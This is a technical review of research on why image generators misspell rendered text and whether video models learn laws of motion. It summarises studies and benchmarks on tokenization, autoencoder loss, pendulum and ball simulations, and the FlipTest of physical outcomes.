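Before a prompt reaches the text encoder, a program divides it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words break into several. The number for "stomach" carries no information about the word's letters, so the encoder can learn the spelling only indirectly, for example from typing errors in its training text.

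In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) measured how much spelling such encoders retain. They kept each encoder fixed, trained the rest of its language model to spell 10,000 words, and tested the whole model on other words. With T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen image generator, the model correctly spelled 66 per cent of the most common words and 65 per cent of the rarest. With ByT5, which receives text as bytes (in English, one for each letter), it spelled 98 per cent of both. T5-XXL did little better on common words because 87 per cent of them were single tokens. PaLM, a language model more than a hundred times larger than T5-XXL's encoder, spelled over 99 per cent of English words correctly without direct access to their letters.

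The researchers then trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder, and asked them for signs with a single word on them. Generators with letter information beat those with T5 by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. Accuracy with letter information was 94 per cent on common words and 83 per cent on rare ones, compared with 75 and 47 per cent for the best generator without it.

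The kinds of mistakes also differed between encoders. Generators with T5 wrote "accomidate" for "accommodate" and sometimes "fighted" for "fought". On 23 irregular verbs, they wrongly added "-ed" in 11 per cent of pictures, apparently because the encoder passed on the word's meaning and tense but not its letters. For at least a tenth of common words, they misspelled the word in all four pictures, which the ByT5 generators never did. This consistency suggests that the T5 generators lacked information about spelling rather than making random sampling errors.

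Dropped, repeated and merged letters occurred with every encoder, so Liu and colleagues attribute them to the image network. ByT5 also differs from T5 in its training languages, which somewhat confounds the comparison, although its smaller share of English should have put it at a disadvantage. Generators that used only ByT5 followed other parts of the prompt less well, but combining it with T5 largely fixed this problem.

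### Strokes lost in compression

A letter 16 pixels tall and 8 wide covers only two positions in a latent with eightfold compression in height and width. Those two positions must hold enough detail to distinguish an "e" from a "c", which may differ by a stroke one or two pixels thick.

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without generating anything. They collected 6,000 real images with 76,126 pieces of text that a recognition program could read correctly. They passed the images through various encoders and decoders, then ran the program again on the results. Modern autoencoders still damaged some of the text, especially small text.

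The damage depends on more than the amount of compression. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several autoencoders on photographs and on text-rich images. The autoencoders of Wan 2.1 and the original Qwen-Image have the same spatial compression and about the same number of weights. Judging by the reported figures, Wan's squared error was about 1.6 times Qwen-Image's on photographs, but almost ten times on text. Qwen-Image-2.0's autoencoder compresses 16-fold in each direction and still roughly matches FLUX.1's eightfold autoencoder on text. Its developers trained it on documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs. These are pixel measurements, though, and Wu and colleagues found that such measurements can differ from people's judgments of whether text is legible.

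Another option is to generate pixels directly. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) credits this design with reducing distortion in text. The model scored 0.979 out of 1 on the English part of LongText-Bench, a common test of text rendering, compared with 0.943 for the larger Qwen-Image. But in *UltraText Bench* (2026), which uses much longer texts, its score fell from 81 out of 100 on English prompts averaging 490 characters to 30 on prompts averaging 2,387. The model has no autoencoder, so the decline must have another cause.

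### Plausible symbols without the rule that joins them

Generators sometimes draw well-formed letters in a meaningless order. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, using artificial writing systems. In one, each picture showed a row of 8 or 16 left and right brackets, with an even number of each. In the other, each picture showed four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two.

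The bracket network soon drew clear brackets, but half its rows broke the rule, the same share that random choice would produce. With 8 brackets, it eventually copied many training pictures, and a quarter of its output still broke the rule. With 16 brackets, it did no better than chance throughout training.

For the digits, the researchers trained on 470 of the 670 valid combinations. A transformer eventually produced valid sums in about 90 per cent of its pictures, and a U-Net, an older design, in 20.6 per cent. Yet fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures from either network showed a valid combination absent from training. Random digits would do so about 2 per cent of the time, so the transformer's high score came from memorising the training combinations.

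To see how the networks drew each symbol, the researchers measured how much of the output in one region $R$ depended on the input in the same region. If $f_R$ is the network's output there and $x_j$ is one input pixel, their local dependency ratio is

$$\mathrm{LDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j\in R}\lVert \partial f_R/\partial x_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{j}\lVert \partial f_R/\partial x_j\rVert^2}\right]$$

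A ratio of 1 means the network draws the symbol without using the rest of the picture. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio started high and fell at about the time it began to reproduce valid sums. Both networks could use the whole picture, so this locality came from training, unlike the built-in locality of the small convolutional networks that drew three-legged trousers.

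The theory explains why training can get stuck. In a row of eight brackets, the other seven determine the eighth, but knowing any six of them doesn't help predict it. Relating one bracket to another therefore doesn't improve a network's predictions, and it would have to combine all seven at once. Lu and colleagues prove that if each output of a simple two-layer network depends only on its own input, the training gradient doesn't move the network towards using the other inputs. They also prove that, in an approximation of early training, a wide network that starts from very small weights moves close to this state, where it can get at most half the rows right.

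The proofs require every pair of symbols to be independent. Real spelling breaks this condition because a "q" strongly predicts a "u". Networks trained on 1,000 common English words or 1,000 common Chinese characters still went through the same stages, from blurs to nonsense to copies of the training data. The researchers also found high local dependency in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 when these models drew text.

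That last result does not show that locality causes commercial generators to misspell words. The small networks had no prompt, so they had to learn the rule from pictures. If a prompt supplies every letter and its position, a generator can draw each letter separately and still spell the word correctly. Locality does more harm when the encoder leaves the spelling uncertain, because neighbouring letters have little influence on each other.

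### How well generators render text in 2026

The best models make few errors when rendering short text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that leading models' scores cluster between 0.96 and 0.99 on LongText-Bench. Despite the benchmark's name, its texts average only about 120 characters, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026).

Longer text separates the models much more. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators on 1,600 designs such as posters, slides and menus. It scored letter shapes separately from the accuracy of the complete text, with penalties for missing, wrong and extra words. *UltraText Bench* uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to rate each picture mainly on correct wording and legibility. Scores below are out of 100, but the two tests use different scales.

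| Model | Letter shapes (*TextCanvasBench*) | Complete text (*TextCanvasBench*) | English, about 490 characters (*UltraText Bench*) | English, about 2,390 characters (*UltraText Bench*) | Chinese, about 740 characters (*UltraText Bench*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 97.7 | 70.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 94.7 | 64.1 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 89.4 | 55.6 | 73.1 | 37.2 | 79.6 |
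| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.5 | 53.1 | 79.7 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.2 | 39.5 | 73.8 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.1 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

Every model draws letters better than it reproduces whole texts. The two tests give different results for how far GPT Image 2 still falls short, and the higher scores may be inflated. The judge in *UltraText Bench* gave full marks to a picture of computer code with visibly degraded small characters. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) found that vision-language models often read an altered word as the familiar one. They did so in 14 per cent of cases when the familiar word had four or five characters, and in 45 per cent when it had at least ten.

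A model can score low on complete text and still get the important information right. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues checked 192 key facts, such as prices and percentages, in pictures by each of five models. GPT Image 2 preserved 189 of them. Weaker models made legible mistakes. Seedream changed a price "per skewer" to a price "per portion", and Boogu gave brown rice two different percentages. When the researchers increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters and kept the key facts the same, accuracy on those facts fell by 12.6 points for Seedream and 22.9 for Boogu.

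Rare Chinese characters remain hard for some generators. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, Qwen-Image drew 92.5 per cent of common characters correctly, 37.1 per cent of less common ones and 6.1 per cent of the rarest. The corresponding figures for LongCat-Image were 98.7, 90.8 and 70.3 per cent. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) describes characters in which most components are correct but one is corrupted or out of place.

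There is less evidence on other scripts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* says that most systems train mainly on English and Chinese lettering and have trouble with the characters, spacing and reading order of other scripts. *LoGAN* (2026), a paper on translating the text in images, found Google's Nano Banana Pro significantly better than its predecessor across a range of languages.

### Which changes the developers credit

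Meituan's developers changed both the encoder and the data. LongCat-Image splits any text in quotation marks into single characters before encoding it. Its training included more than 10 million synthetic pictures of text, with extra examples of the characters it most often got wrong. In a later stage, the developers used a text-recognition program to reward correct lettering. The model uses the architecture and autoencoder of FLUX.1, so neither can explain its advantage over that model. Size doesn't explain its lead over Qwen-Image either, since its image network has 6 billion parameters and Qwen-Image's has 20 billion. The LongCat-Image report does not measure how much each change contributed.

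Qwen-Image-2.0's developers attribute its lettering to the use of a vision-language model as the text encoder, the autoencoder's training on text, and captions that transcribe dense text in the training pictures. They don't separate the effects of these three choices.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT Image 2, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead comes from size, data or design. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) notes that the training data and methods behind FLUX.2's autoencoder are also undisclosed.

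### What a misspelling is evidence of

If a new text encoder removes an error, the error was not evidence about how well the generator models the visual world. A generator that wrote "fighted" could draw every letter in "fought", but its input did not reliably specify which letters to draw. Marcus's inference from a strange picture to a missing model of the world would have failed here, because the missing information was about spelling.

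Errors on unfamiliar strings need a different explanation when the encoder supplies the letters. ByT5 retained the spelling of rare and common words equally well, yet even the best generator still misspelled rare words more often. The image network may therefore have relied partly on having seen the whole word before. Length could also explain some of the gap, since rare words are often longer. *ABHINAW* (2024) found that accuracy dropped quickly beyond six letters for both familiar words and random strings. Comparing a word with a shuffled version of itself would remove the effect of length. If the network's mistakes turned the shuffled version back into the real word, that would be strong evidence that it relies on familiar words.

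Results on rare Chinese characters are harder to interpret. A character is a single symbol in the prompt, however many components it has, so even a character-level encoder doesn't receive its strokes. A generator whose training images almost never included the character may be able to draw every component and still lack the information about which ones to combine. LongCat-Image's remaining gap between common and rare characters fits learning by familiarity, but a prompt that described the components and their positions would be a fairer test of whether the model can put them together.

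## Whether video models learn laws of motion or copy examples

An image model may misspell a sign only because the letters never reached its network. Missing information is less likely to explain a video model's errors when it continues a clip of a moving ball, because the first few frames can contain everything that determines what happens next. Two controlled studies used such clips to test whether video models learn laws of motion, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, concluded that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, concluded that models can learn the law of a swinging pendulum, including a detail that is barely visible in the training clips.

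### Balls in a simulated world

Kang and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulator and rendered three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, a ball falling in a parabola, and two balls colliding head-on without losing energy. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch, with 22.5 to 310 million parameters, on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the remaining 29. A program then measured the velocity of each ball in the output. For $N$ balls and a set $T$ of usable frames, the error is

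$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

where $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ measured in the generated clip and $\hat v_t^i$ is its true velocity in the simulator.

Training speeds ranged from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. On new constant-speed clips from this range, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022, and the 310-million-parameter model with the most data had 0.012. The same measurement on the real clips gives 0.010, so the larger model had almost no room to improve.

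The same large model's error was 0.427 outside the range, with speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6 and with smaller or larger balls. More data did not reliably reduce the error. An 89.5-million-parameter model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Compression did not cause these errors, since encoding and decoding the real clips left the error close to 0.010.

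Small gaps inside the range caused much less trouble. With a narrow gap in the training speeds, the model mostly kept balls at the right speed. When training covered only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the speeds of balls that entered between those ranges drifted towards one of them. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in still images. A generator drew objects of unseen sizes correctly 96.8 per cent of the time when the size lay between training sizes, and 51.5 per cent when it lay beyond them.

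Kang and colleagues had more success with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. The four came from eight types, such as jars and bars, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers reserved ten sets for testing, trained models on some or all of the rest, and asked ten people whether the generated clips obeyed the laws of physics.

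| Model parameters | Sets in training | Training clips | Implausible clips, familiar sets | Implausible clips, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of clips grew along with the number of sets, but results on familiar sets hardly changed, so the variety of sets probably mattered more than the number of clips. The gain doesn't rule out copying. With 60 of the 70 sets in training, every reserved set shares three of its four objects with at least seven training sets, so there is always a close example to copy. The raters also went by first impressions, so they could have accepted a clip that looked plausible but showed the wrong outcome.

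### What the models copy

Kang and colleagues call the models' behaviour case-based generalisation, meaning that a model handles a new case by imitating a similar one from training. To test this, they trained one model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same clips plus their mirror images. Given a slow ball moving right, the first model tended to speed it up, while the second sometimes made it reverse direction. A rule about constant speed would not produce that reversal. The nearest training case in speed and direction is still a ball moving right, so "similar" must mean something closer to similar in appearance.

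They then looked for the features that determine which training example a model imitates. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing blue balls or red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball became a blue square as soon as the opening frames ended. In similar tests of other pairs of features, colour had the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and then shape.

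The test of colour against speed is almost the same as the earlier example, but with the colours swapped. The blue balls in training were fast and the red ones slow, and the model made a slow blue ball move much faster than its opening frames showed. Learning surface statistics should cause this kind of error. When every ball was red, the predictions stayed accurate.

The order seems to follow from how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball of radius $r$ changes its whole area, $\pi r^2$, or about $3.1r^2$. Turning it into the square that just encloses it changes only the corners, $(4-\pi)r^2$, or about $0.9r^2$. Kang and colleagues tested the idea with blue balls and red rings, where turning a ring into a ball also means filling its hole. The model no longer always preserved colour over shape, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring.

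Literal copying doesn't explain all the reported errors. If the unfamiliar speeds were spread evenly over the two outer ranges, a model that always gave the nearest training speed would be wrong by about 0.9 on average. Some test clips had an unfamiliar size but a familiar speed. Even if these made up a third of the total and had no error, the overall average would still be about 0.6. The reported errors for constant speed are lower, between 0.33 and 0.43. This rough estimate suggests that, for unfamiliar speeds, the models' output was on average closer to the correct speed than the nearest training speed was.

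### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues started with six pretrained image-to-video models, including Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights on 5,206 rendered clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received the ceiling's motion and a picture of the lamp, and had to generate a 12-second video of the lamp swinging. Before this training, no model produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

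Suppose that the support moves sideways by $u$ and the lamp hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical. Gravity, damping and the shaking then add up to an angular acceleration of

$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta - 2\zeta\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,\dot\theta - \frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta$$

One dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. $L$ is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period as the lamp, and $\zeta$, which is 0.005 here, sets how quickly the swing dies away. The training loss had no term for this equation. It was the usual flow-matching loss, except that errors on the moving object counted for more than errors in the background. The ordinary loss gives small objects little weight, and this change corrects that. By contrast, Phys-AR, a method that the survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes, directly rewards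 constant speed, parabolas and realistic collisions.

The researchers divided the motion into three tiers, each requiring a more complete model of the pendulum than the last. In the first tier, swings are small, so $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ and the equation becomes linear. The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at close to the lamp's natural frequency, about once every two seconds for a length of one metre. All six models reproduced this resonance, with an error of at most 6 per cent at its peak.

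The second tier depends on the rigid rod, which keeps the lamp on a circle. At distance $D$ from the pivot, a lamp that has moved sideways by $x$ must have risen by

$$z = D-\sqrt{D^2-x^2} \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

A 30° swing on a one-metre rod moves the lamp half a metre sideways and 13 centimetres up. Five of the six models kept the lamp reasonably close to the circle, but SANA-Video 2.0 did not at larger angles.

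The third tier is the subtlest. Because $\sin\theta$ is smaller than $\theta$, gravity pulls a wide swing back less strongly than the linear equation predicts, so wide swings take longer. For a release angle $\theta_0$ in radians, and a period $T_n$ for very small swings,

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right)$$

The lamp's period grows by 7.1 per cent as the amplitude of its swing increases from 10° to 60°. In the training clips, this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement, and most of that came from the 1 per cent of two-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°.

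To test for it, Li, Wang and colleagues first showed the models two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, then stopped the shaking and released the lamp from different angles. Five of the six models lengthened the period, with median increases between 0.60 and 1.32 times the true increase.

| Model | Average sideways error | Resonance | Arc of the rod | Longer period, after two seconds of video | Longer period, from one frame |
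|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 18.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | in 3 of 4 random seeds |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 22.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 24.9 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky World Model 1.0 | 25.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | yes | no | no | no |

A "yes" in the second and third tiers means the result was closer to the truth than to the simpler approximation. This standard is generous, because a model that lengthened the period by 4 per cent would pass even though the correct figure is 7.1 per cent.

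Two seconds is also roughly one full swing, so a model might repeat the period it has just seen. To check, the researchers replaced the opening video with one that ended in the same frame but showed a false swing, whose period did not depend on its width. If the models were repeating what they saw, their periods would have stopped lengthening with width, but the lengthening fell by only 0.02 to 0.20 of the true amount. The models also responded to changes in the shaking that no training clip contained. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

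### Law, state and propagation

The last column of the table needs explaining because the same models succeeded with two seconds of video and failed with one frame. The same visible error, such as a lamp in the wrong place, can occur because the model infers the wrong starting state, uses the wrong rule for how the state changes, or loses or distorts the state between steps.

HunyuanVideo's failure came from the state it inferred from its input. Given a single frame with the lamp at 60°, it produced a lamp that hung in mid-air and never swung. Given two seconds of video of a real swing ending in that position, it produced a swing at once, with the longer period of a wide swing. A single frame doesn't show how fast the lamp is moving, so the model has to treat it as at rest, and the training data had hardly any examples of a lamp at rest so far from the vertical. From 10° and 20°, all six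 models almost always produced a swing.

The researchers also trained Wan on other systems, and it failed to follow the law for a block that rocks on its base. A real block loses speed each time it strikes the floor. Wan's block lost only about 31 per cent as much speed as it should have, and the figure stayed below half even when the researchers gave Wan true frames to start from. The autoencoder preserved the loss of speed, so compression cannot explain the failure. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that impacts are too brief to provide much training signal.

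The models fail to propagate motion correctly from one window of a clip to the next. They generated two seconds at a time, starting each window from the last two seconds of their own output, so small errors in position and speed carried over. Replacing that output with true frames removed 61 to 76 per cent of the sideways error after the first window. In Wan, restarting more often made the swing die away up to twice as fast.

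Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained models from scratch on balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, accuracy held up as clips grew longer. With five, standard models became less accurate, even within a single window, as clips grew longer and collisions depended on earlier ones. Models that generated the clip from earlier frames to later ones stayed almost as accurate on long clips as on short ones. The researchers measured error by restarting the simulator from the generated clip five frames back, so accumulated drift does not explain the difference.

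Using more than about 50 denoising steps did not help, and Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that in an ideal case extra steps shouldn't. The opening frames fix the future of such a scene, so only one clean clip can follow them. The best estimate of the clean clip is normally an average over many candidates, but here it is that single clip at every noise level. A perfect network would therefore have to work out the whole chain of collisions in one pass, with a fixed number of layers. *Apple-$\pi$* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports a similar weakness in existing video models, which did worse when they had to use the result of one law as the starting point for another.

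### How far the two studies disagree

The studies agree on new cases inside the training range. Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the network. Kang's models meet that standard for the law of constant speed, since their error was close to the lowest the measurement allowed. Kang and colleagues also require correct predictions well outside the range.

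The pendulum study tested lengths only slightly outside its training range. Training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the extreme test lengths were 0.70 and 1.76. Because the period grows with the square root of the length, the periods at these extremes lie only 7 or 8 per cent beyond the training range. Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios moved past the nearest training length in the right direction every time. Kang's fastest test balls, by comparison, moved 50 per cent faster than any in training. A model that can extrapolate a little and then fails could produce both results. The image generator in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* behaved this way, drawing sizes correctly up to about four pixels above the training range and two below it.

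Pretraining also makes a difference. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on the lamp clips. These fitted the data with about half Wan's error and lengthened the period after two seconds of video. But they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and they merged three lamps into one because every training clip had shown a single lamp in the centre. The pretrained models kept all three lamps. A close fit to the training clips is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model performs outside them.

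However, pretraining was not enough in Kang's setting. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained model from 2023, on constant-speed clips. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range of speeds and 0.908 outside it, both higher than for a model trained from scratch. Stable Video Diffusion is much older than Wan 2.2, and fine-tuning may have damaged what it had learned, whereas Wan's original weights were frozen. Adapting Wan to Kang's balls with those weights frozen would show whether these differences matter or whether every such model fails on the wider range of speeds.

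Kang's error measure also doesn't separate errors in a ball's state, such as its speed, from violations of the law of motion. If a ball enters at a speed of 5 and then continues steadily at 4, its motion after the sudden change obeys the law of constant speed, but at the wrong speed. Some of the errors outside the training range may therefore be failures to carry an unfamiliar speed into the generated frames. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that researchers can read physical plausibility from a model's internal states even when its video breaks the law in question, which offers some support for separating a model's knowledge from its output. This weakens Kang's conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because a model that replaces an unfamiliar speed with a familiar one, or a blue ball's speed with the usual speed of blue balls, is still relying on resemblance to its training clips.

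### Generators without special training

The pendulum result shows what a pretrained model can learn from a few thousand clips of one system, but it doesn't show that the model had learned the law before seeing them. Tests of generators without this extra training suggest that they mostly don't apply such laws reliably.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, gave nine image-to-video models a picture of a ball at the top of a track with a barrier further along. If the ball starts from rest at height $h_0$, conservation of energy gives its speed $v$ at height $h$ as

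$$v^2 = 2g_{\text{eff}}(h_0-h)$$

where $g_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective gravitational acceleration for a rolling ball. Above $h_0$ the right-hand side is negative, so the ball can never get there. In the generated clips it crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than its starting point, although the prompt did not mention crossing them. Two of the models also took part in the pendulum study. Wan 2.2 cleared two of six impossible barriers and Cosmos 3 Nano four of five.

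The balls sped up in dips and slowed on rises, but they gained little speed down a long, steady slope, as if each part of the track affected them only briefly. In three of the four models that the researchers tested at several clip lengths, the ball took longer to travel the track when the clip was longer, which would not happen if the models applied a stable rule for gravity. Apparent gravity varies with the inverse square of the duration, so it was 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in a three-second clip than in an eight-second one.

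Copying the nearest example may not describe these generators well either. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three older ones by asking for different strengths of gravity in the prompt. In CogVideoX, one random seed gave about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15, and another seed gave about 7.1. This pattern fits neither a single default nor the nearest familiar value. The evidence is limited, because many clips contained no measurable motion and the generators may not have connected words such as "Jupiter" with a rate of falling. A model could ignore such a request and still predict a fall correctly from earlier frames.

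Real footage allows a less exact version of the same test. *Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,487 clips of accidents and cooking mistakes and cut each one where the mishap had become unavoidable, such as when a running child began to stumble. Without help, video models tended to return to the routine action. Their continuations came closer to the real event when they were given a language model's description, based on the same opening frames, of what was about to happen. The video models could evidently generate some accidents that they did not predict on their own.

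### Replies on Kang's simulator

Later researchers have tested different kinds of network on the same simulated balls. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) presents a model that stores a scene in the weights of a small network, and shows example clips in which it handles speeds and sizes outside the training range. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) reports measurements for a video generator with two additions, a structured latent representation of the scene and a component for reasoning about how that representation changes. The training speeds again ran from 1 to 4.

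| Model | Position error inside the range | Position error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Kang's smallest design | 0.081 | 0.705 |
| New model without the dynamics component | 0.066 | 0.297 |
| New model without the structured representation | 0.082 | 0.107 |
| Complete new model | 0.044 | 0.046 |

These figures are for constant speed, the simplest of the tasks. They show that the clips contain enough information to extrapolate from, so the baseline fails because of the network's design or training, not the data. They don't contradict Kang's main claim about scale, because the improvement came from a structure people designed for the purpose. Most of the improvement came from the dynamics component, which alone cut the error outside the training range from 0.705 to 0.107.

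## Whether video models read the physical state of a scene

A video model can have a good rule for how objects fall and still show the wrong outcome because it has misread their positions. In the pendulum study, several models made a lamp swing correctly when given two seconds of video but not when given a single frame, which showed that the rule and the reading can fail separately. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how models read a scene, using pictures in which a small shift in an object's position reverses what happens next.

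### Boundaries where the outcome flips

Take a 20-centimetre cube near the edge of a desk. It stays put while its centre of mass is above the desk and falls once the centre is past the edge, so close to that point a few millimetres decide the outcome. If $m$ is the distance of the centre of mass past the edge, counted as negative while it is still above the desk, the outcome is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

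where 1 means that the cube falls. The cube's colour and the lighting make no difference. Two pictures from either side of the boundary form a minimal pair.

The benchmark, FlipTest, applies this idea to 25 tasks, such as balls that may or may not fit through a pipe, seesaws, rows of dominoes and rings thrown at a post. Ten tasks are simulated and 15 use realistic everyday scenes, with 1,680 starting frames in total. Luo and colleagues gave these frames to 11 video models, with a prompt that listed the possible outcomes without indicating which was correct, and each model generated one video per frame. Two vision-language models from Google then judged which outcome each video showed, regardless of how realistic the motion looked.

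The easiest level has 300 pairs of frames, with one frame on each side of a boundary. A model solves a pair only if both of its videos show the right outcome.

A model could also change its output in response to any small difference in the picture, so the next level adds controls. Each control group has four frames at equal distances, for example with the cube's centre of mass 3 cm inside the edge, 1 cm inside, 1 cm past it and 3 cm past it. Every step moves the cube by 2 cm, but only the middle one changes what should happen. The selective sensitivity is

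$$\mathrm{SS} = \mathrm{CFR} - \mathrm{SFR}$$

where CFR, the crossing flip rate, is how often the model's outcome changes at the middle step, and SFR, the same-side flip rate, is how often it changes at the outer steps. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always shows the same outcome scores 0, and so on average does one that picks outcomes at random.

The strictest level is a sweep of 30 positions per scene across the boundary, most of them close to it. The share of videos in which the cube falls should jump from 0 to 1 at $m=0$. The controls and sweeps use only simulated scenes, where the boundary is known exactly.

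### Why the best model scores below chance

Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, solving 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3 per cent. No other model solved more of the simulated pairs. Tossing a coin for each frame would solve 25 per cent of pairs.

A score below chance sounds as if the models had learned physics backwards, but a much duller habit produces it. Suppose that a model shows the cube falling with probability $p$, whatever the picture. Its chance of solving a pair is then

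$$p(1-p)$$

This is 25 per cent for $p=0.5$, 9 per cent for $p=0.9$, and zero for a model that always draws the same outcome, even though such a model gets one frame in every pair right. Most of the failures were of this kind:

| Result of the pair | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, realistic | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, simulated | All 11 models, realistic | All 11 models, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 47 | 8 | 307 | 60 |
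| Same outcome in both videos | 86 | 100 | 912 | 857 |
| Outcomes swapped | 4 | 4 | 55 | 42 |
| Unclear, or the judges disagreed | 13 | 38 | 376 | 691 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 1,650 | 1,650 |

Comparing right pairs with swapped pairs is fairer than comparing the score with 25 per cent. A model that ignores the deciding variable should produce right and swapped pairs equally often, because each has probability $p(1-p)$. Simulated scenes gave 60 right pairs and 42 swapped pairs, which is not far from even. Realistic scenes gave 307 and 55, so the models responded to something that distinguishes the frames.

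Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar visual cues. Some of the realistic pairs differ in obvious ways, such as a brush loaded with paint and a clean one. The models solved an average of 52.7 per cent of the pairs in which a held cup would or wouldn't nest inside another, but only 4.5 per cent of the pairs with an object near the edge of a desk. The paper's subtitle, *Video World Models Fail to Learn the World State*, therefore fits the simulated scenes better than the realistic ones. Still, a model could get the paintbrush right because the scene resembles other footage of painting, so these successes are weak evidence that the models have learned world structure.

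On the controls, selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and no model's score was clearly different from zero. The models changed their outcome about as often when the cube moved without crossing the boundary as when it crossed. In the sweeps, the three video models tested had flat response curves. The event was at most 6 percentage points more common past the boundary than before it, and the curves stayed flat even at the far ends. On each task, each model mostly produced the same outcome.

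Extra training in visual reasoning didn't help either. A version of Wan 2.2 with this training solved 14.0 per cent of pairs on average, the same as the original.

### Perception, dynamics and rendering

Predicting the outcome as a video takes three stages: extracting the state from the picture (perception), working out what that state leads to (dynamics), and drawing the result (rendering). A video model does all three in one network. To find out which stage fails, Luo and colleagues compared the video models with systems that separate the stages or leave one out.

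Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model that answers in words and does no rendering, was given the same frames and got both answers right for 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs. In the sweeps it was right on 74.2 per cent of frames. Most of its errors were close to the boundary, and at the positions right beside the boundary it was right only 38 per cent of the time. On the controls, the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer at 61 per cent of the crossing steps and 15 per cent of the others, a selective sensitivity of 0.46.

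When Gemini 4 Argon could write and run code to measure the picture before answering, it solved 93.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and made only three errors on the 480 sweep frames. Once this agent had measured the state, it could easily work out the consequences. Another version also rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator and ran it forward, but this changed its answer in only four of 761 cases.

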